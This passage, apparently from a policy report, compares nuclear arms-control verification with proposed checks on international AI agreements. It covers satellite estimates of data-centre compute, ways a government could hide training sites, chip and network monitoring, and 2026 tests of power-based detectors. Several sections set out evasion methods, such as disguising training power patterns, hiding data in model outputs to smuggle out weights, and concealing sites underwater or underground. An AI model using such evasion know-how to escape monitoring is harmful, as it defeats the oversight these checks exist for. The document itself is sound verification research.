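The department's doubts for 2024 were about warheads. It could not publish Russian totals for missiles and launchers, because Russia no longer supplied them, but it did not suggest that Russia had exceeded the limits on them. Launchers are hard to hide, for reasons that Morić, a physicist at Princeton University, and Korda, of the Federation of American Scientists, give in *Inspections without Inspectors* (2025). The silo for an American Minuteman missile is about 24 metres deep and nearly 8 metres wide, so digging one leaves about 1,100 cubic metres of earth on the surface. In 2021 private analysts using commercial satellite images found hundreds of new silos in northern China in two months. Submarines, bombers and mobile launchers come from a few factories whose locations are well known.

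The State Department explained, however, that it had lost three sources of information about warhead numbers. Data exchanges had given it the total every six months, with a figure for each missile base and submarine base. It had learned from notifications when a missile went into storage or came back into service, which removed its warheads from the count or restored them. Inspectors had confirmed the number on one missile at a time, and the risk that they would expose a false figure had discouraged Russia from declaring one.

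Suppose a Russian submarine has 16 missiles with four warheads each. When it goes into long-term maintenance and the crew unloads the missiles, Russia's total of deployed warheads falls by 64, or about four per cent of the 1,550 limit. The total rises by the same amount when the submarine returns to sea. Analysts can watch the submarine come and go by satellite, but if each missile now carries six warheads, analysts who assume four will underestimate the total by 32. A country already close to the limit could exceed it this way, perhaps without meaning to, and without any large operation that would show up in satellite images.

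Inspections would have reduced the uncertainty, though the department acknowledged that they would not have removed all of it. The United States missed nearly 60 missile checks between March 2020 and February 2026. With random sampling, that many checks would have had about a 95 per cent chance of finding extra warheads if one missile in 20 had carried them, and about a 45 per cent chance if one in 100 had.

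The finding of high confidence for 2024 shows that the American government was willing to rely on its own sensors to rule out a large breach, as it had under SALT. Morić and Korda go too far in taking it as proof that remote monitoring can detect significant violations for years after inspections end. No one knows of a large Russian build-up in those years that the satellites could have caught or missed. American analysts also still had 12 years of declarations to work from, the last dated September 2022, and that knowledge was going out of date.

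In 2026, after the treaty expired, the US Strategic Command estimated Russia's whole stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, including 2,600 for long-range forces, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). It was the first such figure the US government had published in more than 30 years. The 2,600 is 1,050 more than New START allowed on deployed forces, but much of the difference is probably in storage or assigned to bombers, since the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. The estimate does not include the number of warheads on missiles.

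### Would a neutral inspectorate have lasted?

Each side had admitted the other's inspectors in return for the right to send its own, so either could end the arrangement by refusing. The other could then withhold the same access or data, as the United States did in 2023. The US countermeasures were meant to pressure Russia, but Russia did not return to the arrangement, and each government knew less about the other as a result. In a January 2026 letter to the secretary of state, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) used Russia's violations as an argument against the treaty itself.

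Bad relations alone had not stopped the inspections, which continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and after the INF Treaty collapsed in 2019. By August 2022, however, the United States was arming Ukraine in its war with Russia. The pandemic probably mattered too, because it had already paused inspections, so Moscow only had to decline to restart them rather than expel anyone. The two sides did keep up one exchange, warning each other of missile launches under a 1988 agreement that involves no access to bases and helps prevent either from mistaking a test for an attack.

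Russia's stated objection was to American inspectors, so it might have been more willing to admit an international staff. The best evidence is that the IAEA reached the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine in September 2022, a month after Russia refused the Americans. Russia let some of the agency's staff remain there. When Russia revoked its ratification of the test ban treaty in 2023, it also said it would keep running its stations in the shared monitoring network.

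But Zaporizhzhia was a civilian plant on Ukrainian territory, and Russia had its own reasons for wanting international witnesses to the shelling there. Opening a missile in Russia would have been a much larger concession, and the agency's neutrality has not protected its access elsewhere. North Korea allowed its inspectors only limited visits, after long negotiations, and expelled them in April 2009 (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in the summer of 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites. Iran was punishing the agency for the actions of two member states, much as Russia had halted inspections over Ukraine.

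An international inspectorate would therefore probably not have kept counting Russian warheads during the war. But it might have continued to receive some data, because Russia could have sent its declarations to an agency without appearing to reward Washington.

### Cooperative technical means

Morić and Korda proposed a way to check the limits without inspectors, which they call "cooperative technical means". Under the older treaties, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Under their proposal, each side would also arrange its forces so that the satellites could count them. The superpowers had done this on a small scale under the INF Treaty and START I, when they opened the garages of mobile launchers on request.

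The two sides would first reaffirm New START's limits and resume data exchanges and notifications. They could do so informally, which would avoid a vote in the US Senate, and discuss problems in a new consultative commission. A check on one silo missile would then go roughly like this:

1. The United States chooses a silo and a short period when one of its satellites will pass overhead. It sends both to Russia over a secure channel.
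2. The Russian crew opens the silo. If the only question is whether it holds a missile, the satellite looks inside.
3. To count warheads, the crew also lifts off the missile's front section, removes the outer casing and leaves the re-entry vehicles in the open.
4. The satellite photographs them, and analysts compare the number with Russia's declaration.

This needs very sharp pictures. A re-entry vehicle half a metre wide would be five pixels across at a resolution of 10 centimetres, but fewer than two at the 30 centimetres of good commercial satellites. Morić and Korda show a commercial picture of open submarine tubes in which they cannot tell missile canisters from protective seals. American military satellites can do better. In 2019 Trump published a secret photograph of a failed Iranian launch, and private analysts worked out that the satellite had a resolution of at least 10 centimetres.

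Other weapons would need less preparation. Crews would paint bombers and mobile launchers with codes large enough to read in satellite images. Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, would count the aircraft at a base and show when to take a sharper picture. The host country could cover the roads to warhead storage sites with compacted sand or lay metal chains across them, so that a passing truck would leave a mark that radar could detect.

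The two men concede that a picture cannot show whether a re-entry vehicle holds a nuclear warhead or is a decoy, so the count would give only an upper limit. They also concede that a host could put a dummy in an empty silo, and that small-scale cheating would remain possible. But they argue that these checks would disturb bases less than visits do, so the parties could agree on more of them. If five per cent of missiles carried extra warheads, 30 checks a year would have a 79 per cent chance of finding at least one, compared with 40 per cent for New START's ten. The crew would still have to take a missile apart for every warhead count, however, so military commanders might resist a larger quota.

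The proposal also has no substitute for inspectors' ability under New START to keep in sight the vehicles and equipment that lifted and carried the front section. The crew could keep the re-entry vehicles covered until the satellite arrived, and could remove two warheads under the cover while nobody was watching. Requiring the front section to stay uncovered from the start would help, but only if satellites passed over often enough to catch the crew at work. Morić and Korda cite an estimate that loading a large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, and removing a warhead or two would probably be quicker.

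Morić and Korda think their plan would be easier to negotiate because it avoids the sensitive issue of visits. That may be true of a future Russian government, or of China, which has never accepted limits on its nuclear forces. But in 2023 Russia also stopped its data exchanges and notifications, which did not require it to let inspectors in. In December 2024 it repeated its promise to respect the limits, but declined to discuss American concerns or supply information that might have eased them.

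## Watching a rival's AI data centres from outside

To limit AI as SALT limited missile silos, the United States and China would need something that each could count without entering the other's territory. AI models are unsuitable because they are computer files that anyone who has them can copy. But training an advanced model takes an enormous amount of AI compute, the processing that specialised AI chips do, which is measured in operations (single calculations such as one multiplication). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the largest training runs of the time at about 10²⁵ operations.

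Only a few companies can make AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), one Taiwanese firm makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch firm builds the machines that print the finest circuits. The chips then go into data centres, the largest of which use as much electricity as a city. Most proposals for limiting AI therefore focus on the chips and the buildings that hold them. A satellite can see a data centre, as it can a missile silo, but not the chips inside, just as it can't see the warheads on a missile.

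### Five ways of watching

Wasil and colleagues drew up an early list of national technical means for AI. They use the term more broadly than the nuclear treaties did, to cover any method that needs little or no access to the suspected country, including informants and bank records as well as satellites.

| Method | What it could reveal | How a government could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images, including thermal ones | Cooling units, deliveries of equipment, heat | Build underground; pump the heat into a large body of water |
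| Monitoring electricity use | Consumption typical of a large group of chips | Disguise the use; put the data centre inside a power plant |
| Customs records | More chips entering a region than its declared sites need | Make chips at home; use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | Large payments to chip makers | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Sites known to employees, contractors or neighbours | Secrecy; keep the project small |

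Chip sales can be used to estimate how many AI chips exist, and so how many could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that companies known by name owned 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Another 1.12 million were in China, with no owner named, and 3.36 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the chips in these two groups, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden site. A site with a million chips would match the largest known today, so this limit is not very reassuring.

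Electricity records would be of limited help in identifying AI data centres. Steady power use day and night would distinguish a data centre from an office, but not from a smelter, paper mill or cryptocurrency mine. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some of which use as much as 500 megawatts. A rival would also have to steal the records or persuade the other government to share them, and the records would not cover a site with its own power plant.

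Later proposals add a few more sources of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests examining the records of firms that supply data centres with specialised equipment other than chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that intelligence agencies already have ways to detect underground construction.

The United States and China both have the satellites to watch each other's data centres. China had more than 640 Earth-observation satellites in orbit in early 2026, second only to the United States, and its best commercial images were as sharp as American ones, according to the Hindustan Times' *How Chinese satellites have boosted Iran’s war effort*. Private analysts are in a weaker position because satellite firms can cut them off, as American firms did to researchers and journalists during the war with Iran that year,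 under pressure from the Trump administration. Most public evidence about data centres comes from analysts who depend on such firms.

### From cooling units to a chip count

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how a non-profit research institute estimates the number of chips at a site from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the amount of cooling is a good guide to the amount of power. The institute's analysts work as follows:

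1. They find the site, usually from company announcements, news reports or databases. If they know only the county, they search satellite images for large areas of cleared land.
2. They confirm that it is an AI data centre by looking for three features together: cooling units on or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.
3. They identify the type of cooling and count the units and fans, using images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products converts the count into cooling capacity.
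4. They divide this by an overhead factor, because lights and power supplies also give off heat. The result is the IT power, the electricity that the computers themselves use.
5. They divide the IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. If they do not know the type of chip, they infer it from what the site's owner was buying about three months earlier.
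6. They convert the result into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the site's peak speed. The H100 is a widely used chip made by the American company Nvidia.

Suppose the cooling equipment implies 100 megawatts of IT power, and each chip uses 700 watts. Multiplying by 1.74, the institute's general factor for servers and network, gives 1,218 watts per chip, so the site holds about 82,000 chips.

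The largest uncertainty is in the third step. Specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity could be twice or half the estimate, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. In practice the errors have been smaller. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model gave 210.5 megawatts for seven cooling towers, and a permit implied about 212. Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with other evidence, they were 77 to 118 per cent of the reference figure. But the analysts had adjusted the model to fit some of those figures, so this range probably overstates its accuracy. They claim more cautiously that 80 per cent of estimates are within a factor of 1.4. For the site estimated at 82,000 chips, that means between about 59,000 and 115,000.

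Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a much larger error. The analysts once took air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might have missed a smaller error. They compare several sources where they can. Six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and the analysts settled on 147.

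In late November 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. It estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute on 3 December, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. A year earlier the estimate was 15 per cent, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. This is fast progress for a small private group, but most of the sites are in the United States, where local governments publish building and air-quality permits. An American agency watching China would have better satellites than Epoch but far fewer permits to consult.

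Large Chinese projects are still visible. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* reports an Al Jazeera investigation that used satellite pictures to follow a site at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia. In July 2025 it was farmland and a small village. By late October 2026 the developer, Envision, had handed over a first phase of about 200 megawatts. Envision says the finished site could hold up to a million AI processors, but the pictures cannot show how many the company has obtained.

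### Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite images of two sites with statements by their owners and local authorities. The author is a trained imagery analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's project.

The first site is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where a company called Khazna was building a 100-megawatt data centre. On 15 October 2024 Khazna announced that it had broken ground, and a satellite picture from the day before showed fresh earthworks. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the "steel structures" were complete. A picture taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". Its original plan to open by the third quarter of 2025 was unrealistic,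 and by April 2025 it was promising a first phase in December 2026.

The second is Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI. The local utility had published the planned capacity of one substation there, 150 megawatts. The analyst saw another of about the same size and inferred that it would have about the same capacity. The utility had already announced a further 150 megawatts for the site, so this only tested the method. From the cooling equipment, the analyst made a much looser estimate of 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300. An outsider could tell such a site from a 30-megawatt one, but could not tell whether it exceeded a 300-megawatt limit by a third.

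Pictures were better evidence about the gas turbines that powered Colossus. xAI had permits for 15, and photographs taken from an aircraft in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints the company began removing the extra ones, and a satellite picture in October showed 12. Turbines can be counted much as silos were, because they are large and stand outdoors. But local campaigners could hire an aircraft to fly over Memphis, while a rival government would have to rely on satellites.

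In both cases the analyst already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists warns that finding even very large data centres from pictures alone may not be feasible, because the buildings can look too ordinary. Pictures also show construction better than they show what a finished site is doing.

Thermal images can fill part of that gap. In December 2025 SatVu (2025), which sells them, published one of a bitcoin miner's data centre in Rockdale, Texas, in which heat from the chillers and transformers showed which parts were active. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, reports in *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* that a 50-megawatt building at the Vineland site was not operating in March 2026, although its reported start date was the previous October. Companies publish their successes, so these examples may make thermal images look more reliable than they are.

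### How small a site could break a limit

Suppose a treaty forbade any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, but chips spend much of a run waiting for data from one another. If each chip runs at 40 per cent of its peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the limit in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take 290 days.

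*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that the chips at the larger site would draw about 70 megawatts, and the servers and network would bring the total to about 150. The smaller site would therefore use about 15 megawatts. The table extends the calculation to smaller sites and to a stricter limit of 10²⁴ operations. Its last column is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's account of the cooling needed at each size.

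| H100 chips | Power (megawatts) | Time to 10²⁶ | Time to 10²⁴ | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 | 29 days | 7 hours | Large buildings with long rows of cooling units |
| 10,000 | 15 | 290 days | 3 days | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 8 years | 29 days | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.15 | 79 years | 290 days | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning |

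Analysts would be able to pick out an AI data centre with 100,000 chips in satellite images, unless its owner had gone to great lengths to hide it. A site with 10,000 chips would also be visible, but they would have little reason to single it out, because there are so many data centres of that scale. A 2023 estimate put the number above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, which was probably an undercount. Analysts would first need another reason to suspect the site, such as a shipment of chips.

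Koopmanschap and Barten are somewhat more optimistic about sites of this size. They think sites with 10,000 H100s are still mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, but that detection becomes much harder below that. They acknowledge that the threshold rests on a single study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of images and missed all four smaller ones. Standard Amazon data centres are an exception because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI says one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

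How much a missed site matters depends on the treaty. If the treaty capped each country's total compute, 10,000 hidden chips would be a small violation, like ten hidden missiles under SALT II. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, more than a hundred times as many. But if the treaty banned a dangerous kind of training, one hidden run could be a serious violation, as one SS-20 was under the INF Treaty, and the cheating government would need to hide the site for only 290 days.

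### Concealment

The figures so far assume that nobody is hiding the site. Wasil and colleagues considered infrared images particularly promising against concealment, because the heat from so many chips is difficult to mask. Teague and colleagues tested this idea on the sea floor. They assumed 75 to 100 sealed capsules holding the equivalent of 100,000 H100s and giving off up to 200 megawatts of heat. Warming a cubic metre of seawater by one degree takes about 4 million joules. If the capsules formed a cluster 100 metres wide and their heat mixed through the top 10 metres of water, a current of v metres a second would warm by

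200,000,000 ÷ (4,000,000 × 100 × 10 × v) = 0.05 ÷ v degrees

In a current of 0.17 metres a second, the warming is 0.3 degrees, about as much as the sea surface varies naturally. Coastal currents are usually faster, so a thermal satellite would probably not detect the site. It would be much easier to detect in calm, shallow water.

An underwater site would be hard to maintain, and large training runs need constant repairs. When Meta trained one of its models on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians often fix these faults by unplugging a part or cleaning a cable, which would be difficult on the sea floor. Satellites could also watch the shipyards that make pressure vessels and the 20 to 30 ships able to lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would more likely hide a data centre underground or in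 an ordinary industrial building. Workers and equipment could come and go there without attracting notice, and a mine would give a reason for digging.

Such a site would still need power and cooling, but the signs would be easier to explain away. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also predicts that sites with strong security would be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a government that tried hard might be able to hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end of that range would be difficult. Nobody has publicly tested these judgements against a government that was hiding a site.

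SALT I banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification, and an AI treaty could include a similar clause covering cooling equipment. Without one, a country could legally put a roof over its chillers. The clause would not help with sites completed before the treaty, but analysts could search old satellite pictures for signs of their construction.

### Dispersed sites, rented chips and better methods

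A government could also split the work among several sites, each of which might look like an ordinary company's data centre. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each could together reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days if splitting the work caused no slowdown. Links between distant sites are much slower than those inside a building, so the run would take longer, but researchers are finding ways to train with less communication.

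A company that rents chips does not need to build a data centre. Epoch AI often cannot tell who is using a site, or how much of it, because AI companies rent computers from others under secret contracts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* marks the site's user as "speculative", even though its owner is certain. A Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia, for example, where Epoch AI lists a site of 473 megawatts, and American satellites watching China would not detect them. Renting caused little trouble for nuclear treaties, because neither superpower rented out its missiles. An AI treaty would need a rule for whether rented chips count against the customer's country or the owner's.

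Technical progress would weaken any limit that inspectors could enforce only at large sites. Google's Omaha site had the equivalent of 199,000 H100s on 237 megawatts in September 2026, and Epoch AI projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, which would be 2.7 times as much compute per megawatt. At that efficiency, a hidden 15-megawatt site could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 85 days instead of 290.

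Better training methods also mean that fewer operations are needed for a given ability. If the number fell a hundredfold, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ to prevent the same systems, and a container of 100 chips could exceed the lower limit in 290 days. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set a fixed ceiling on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. No known method of watching from outside would reliably find the smallest sites able to exceed the lowest ceiling. Tracking chips from the factory would be more useful because it works regardless of a site's size, but it would miss chips hidden before tracking began.

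### What the site is computing

Even a perfect estimate of a site's chips would not show what the chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. SatVu's thermal image of Rockdale showed heat from a bitcoin mine, but chips training an AI model could have looked similar.

The problem is greatest at the largest sites, whose locations are already known. At the rate assumed above, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than three days if all its chips worked on one run. A satellite could confirm that the site was running during those days, but not whether the chips were working on one run or answering customers' questions. A rival would need evidence from inside the site to tell the difference.

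## Checking what a rival's AI data centres are used for

To learn what the chips in a known data centre are doing, a rival would need the owner to declare its work, as under START I, and would then need a way to check the declaration. Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into four claims to check:

- The owner did the work it declared.
- That work kept to the rules.
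- The declared chips did no other large job.
- The owner has no other large group of chips.

"Large" here means thousands of advanced chips working for several months. A cheating government would exploit whichever of the four claims was hardest to check, so strong checks on the other three would achieve little. START I's inspectors could apply its rules more easily, because they could count a missile's warheads to tell whether it carried too many.

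### START I's tools applied to AI

The table sets five of START I's tools beside their nearest counterparts for AI.

| START I tool | Counterpart for AI | What exists | What is only a design | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exchange | Declared sites, chips and training runs | Signed records of small training jobs | Confidential declarations of models, data and code | An agreement that requires them |
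| Unique identifiers | A registry of chips | Secret keys built into some chips | Chips that prove roughly where they are | Keys that a government could not extract |
| Telemetry | Records of chip activity | Activity counters; laboratory tests of sensors | Taps and sensors for whole data centres | Equipment that both sides trust |
| Portal monitoring | Counting chips as they leave factories | A small number of factories to watch | Tracing sampled chips from factory to scrapping | A reliable record of chips already sold |
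| Spot checks | Re-running a sample of declared work | Exact re-running of some AI work | Secure computers for re-running a rival's work | The secure computers; dependable tests for faked results |

A training job can already produce a record that an outsider can check. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a trial system that lists the model, data and settings used, along with digital fingerprints of the files, and signs the list so that later tampering can be detected. The system handles only simple jobs, such as sorting images into categories. An American executive order temporarily required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, 2026), but they reported to their own government, not to a rival.

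A chip's serial number could be copied as easily as a missile's, but a secret key inside the chip would be harder to copy. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe chips that prove their location by answering messages from servers around the world. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal must go both ways, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. But if the owner extracted the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes security devices attached to chips, which would also let an owner show that all the chips it bought for a site are connected to each other there.

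The closest match to missile telemetry is the counters that Nvidia chips already keep. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of them once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, without slowing the chip. Their program recognised training with about 98 per cent accuracy, but only 43 per cent for one disguised form. The counters also sit inside the owner's machines, whereas the rival's own sensors would provide an independent check, as each side's own recordings did under START I.

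Monitors counting chips at the factory would have to handle far more items than the monitors at Votkinsk did. One forecast had Nvidia shipping 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, or at least 4,000 a day, so monitors would have to track random samples. Neither the United States nor China controls the chip factories in Taiwan, so the two could not simply let each other monitor one of their own factories, as the superpowers did.

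AI is better suited to spot checks than nuclear weapons are. Computers could check thousands of records a day, compared with START I's ten warhead inspections a year. If an owner had misreported one record in 1,000, a random sample of 3,200 would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record, by the same formula that applies to warheads.

### Six layers

Baker and his co-authors group more than 20 methods into six "layers". Each layer could in principle check all four claims by itself, so a cheat who got past one would still face the others.

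Security features inside the chips would reveal the most about what a data centre is used for. A feature called secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, which could sign a record of every job. A chip could also be made to stop working unless its licence is regularly renewed. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced related features, and the UK AI Security Institute used some of them in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test a model confidentially. But the owner keeps physical control of the chips, and a rival may not trust the factory that made them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. If the features in existing chips proved too weak, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

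Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between machines, which analysts could compare with the declared work. The parties could add taps to existing data centres, but tapping every link between chips would require new hardware, because some links are inside the same package as the chips. Analysts could not check encrypted traffic unless the owner handed over the key.

Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as electric power. A hidden job might reveal itself if the declared work runs more slowly than it should, the chips use more power than that work needs, or the pattern of power use doesn't fit it. Putting a sensor on each chip would mean making and installing millions of devices. Putting one on each rack of machines would be cheaper but less precise.

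The other three layers depend on people. Whistleblower programmes would give employees regular private meetings with the other side's officials, so that a person with something to report would not stand out. The programmes might also pay employees for true reports. Interviewers would question staff on an agreed list of topics and look for inconsistencies. Intelligence agencies would keep spying, as they did throughout the nuclear treaties.

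These methods work because many people know what a large AI project is doing. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Governments could start using these methods now, whereas Baker and his colleagues expect that a determined state could defeat the three technical layers until much more research is done. They also concede that a government might use only a few carefully vetted people on a project, and that the number needed will fall as AI takes over more of the work. Whistleblowing would matter most, but probably work worst, in a country that punishes unapproved contact with foreign officials.

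### One training run, step by step

Suppose an agreement requires each side to declare its large training runs, and a company trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 29 days, using 10²⁶ operations. Under the proposals of Baker and his co-authors, the checks might go like this (the numbers are invented):

1. Before the run, inspectors count the chips, put cameras at the doors and fit sensors to the power cables and taps to some network links.
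2. Every hour the company saves a snapshot of the half-trained model. It sends the rival a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the contents but changes if anyone alters a single digit. The company can't rewrite its account later.
3. Meanwhile the sensors record the site's power use, and the taps record a sample of its traffic.
4. After the run, the rival picks ten of the 696 hours at random. The company supplies the snapshots, data and code for those hours.
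5. A separate group of secure computers, called a trusted cluster, repeats each hour's training and compares the result with the next snapshot. It then runs any agreed tests on the finished model.
6. The rival adds up the chip time. If the site was busy for 40 days and the declared work explains only 29, the other 11 days were enough for 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than a third of the declared run.

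Re-running is slow on a small cluster. One hour's work for 100,000 chips takes 1,000 chips about 100 hours, so ten checks would last six weeks, longer than the original run. If the company saved a snapshot every minute, 100 checks would take only a week, but it would have to store about 42,000 snapshots. Rounding may make the repeated result differ slightly from the original, so the checks must allow for small differences, which an owner could use to hide things. Researchers have also shown how a company might fake snapshots for training it never did, and further tests would have to catch this.

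The cluster would hold the company's most valuable secrets. A leaked list of missile bases would not have let the other superpower build a missile, but a rival that copied a model would have the model itself. Baker and his co-authors therefore propose dividing control of the cluster. The rival would supply and operate the computers, so that it could trust the results. The company would guard the room, search people as they leave and block radio signals, so that only a short message such as "pass" or "fail" gets out. The Trilateral Initiative's red and green light had the same purpose, but both sides had to trust one sealed instrument, whereas here each side would control its own safeguards.

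It would still be asking a lot of a company. A small leak might go unnoticed. The rival would also have to either show its tests in advance, which would help a cheat prepare for them, or keep them secret, which would make the company wonder what information they were extracting.

### Physical access as a substitute

Scher and Thiergart judged in November 2024 that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research, but argued that governments could often make up for missing technology by granting more physical access. An agreement can start before chips are able to report their own location, because inspectors can visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras. American inspectors at Votkinsk likewise started work without their X-ray machine.

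One of the more promising ideas requires access to the building but not to the owner's code. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could confirm that a site's chips were in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Such groups could serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run.

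But the more access an owner grants, the more it reveals, and this trade-off made the superpowers refuse inspectors for so long. Counting chips and measuring cables would expose little that a rival could use. Temporary access to code would expose far more, though Scher and Thiergart suggest it would make training easier to recognise from power readings.

### Watching what leaves the building

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a kind of portal monitoring for data. A device sits where a data centre's cables meet the outside world and sends the rival a hash of everything that passes in or out. The rival can later demand the data behind any hash, and a secure facility checks that the declared work produced it. The owner could still run a secret job, but the device should make it hard to get the results out.

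The rival supplies the processor that makes the hashes, and that processor might send out more than hashes. The data centre's owner therefore puts a glass splitter on the outgoing fibre and receives a copy of every message. The splitter has no electronics, so neither side has to trust a chip that the other could have altered.

An owner could also hide signals in the labels attached to each data packet, or in the packets' timing. To prevent this, the device overwrites the labels with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. So that neither side can choose the random numbers, each commits to a number in secret, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines the two.

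The biggest gap in these checks is that a data centre's owner could hide data in the AI's answers. Checkers have to tolerate small variations when they regenerate an answer, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would let an owner hide about 0.1 bits in each word fragment the model writes. At a site with 200,000 chips, each writing 2,000 fragments a second, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly repeatable answers would close the gap, and some AI systems already produce them under fixed conditions.

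Nobody has tried this design in hardware yet, though its inventors think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. It also assumes that data can leave the building only through the cables, so somebody would have to search the building for radios and other hidden links.

### The tests of 2026

Several experiments in 2026 tried to hide training from sensors. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a detector only to the permitted work, answering questions and idling, so that anything else would look unusual. It caught all 188 bursts of training he had hidden among this work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

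The detector's accuracy depended on its sample of honest work. When Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into about half an hour of the recordings used to set the alarm level, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training. Testing it on openly run training did not reveal the fault. An inspector who records a reference on a rival's chip has a harder task than the Americans who measured sample Soviet missiles under the INF Treaty, because he must be sure the chip is doing only honest work before he has a tool to check this.

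Power readings from a whole data centre are noisier than those from one chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the rhythm of training, in which chips draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, about once a second. A meter that took two readings a second was enough to detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs. Only one of eight disguises worked, which was to vary the amount of work in each cycle greatly. It hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute stretches, but the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs over a full day. The cheat also needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute for the same result. These figures come from simulated data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would cause false alarms.

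Power readings are much worse at limiting how much hidden work a site has done. In their other paper, Kimpson and colleagues show why. Leaving aside cooling and idle power, the hidden work, as a share of the machine's capacity, can be as large as

h × (r₁ − r₂) ÷ r₃

where h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r₁ and r₂ are the most and least energy that one declared operation might plausibly take, and r₃ is the least energy that a hidden operation could take. Suppose the declared work uses half the capacity, its operations take between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy, and a hidden operation can take as little as 0.5. The owner could then do the declared work as cheaply as possible and hide 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 40 per cent of capacity, within a total that still looked honest.

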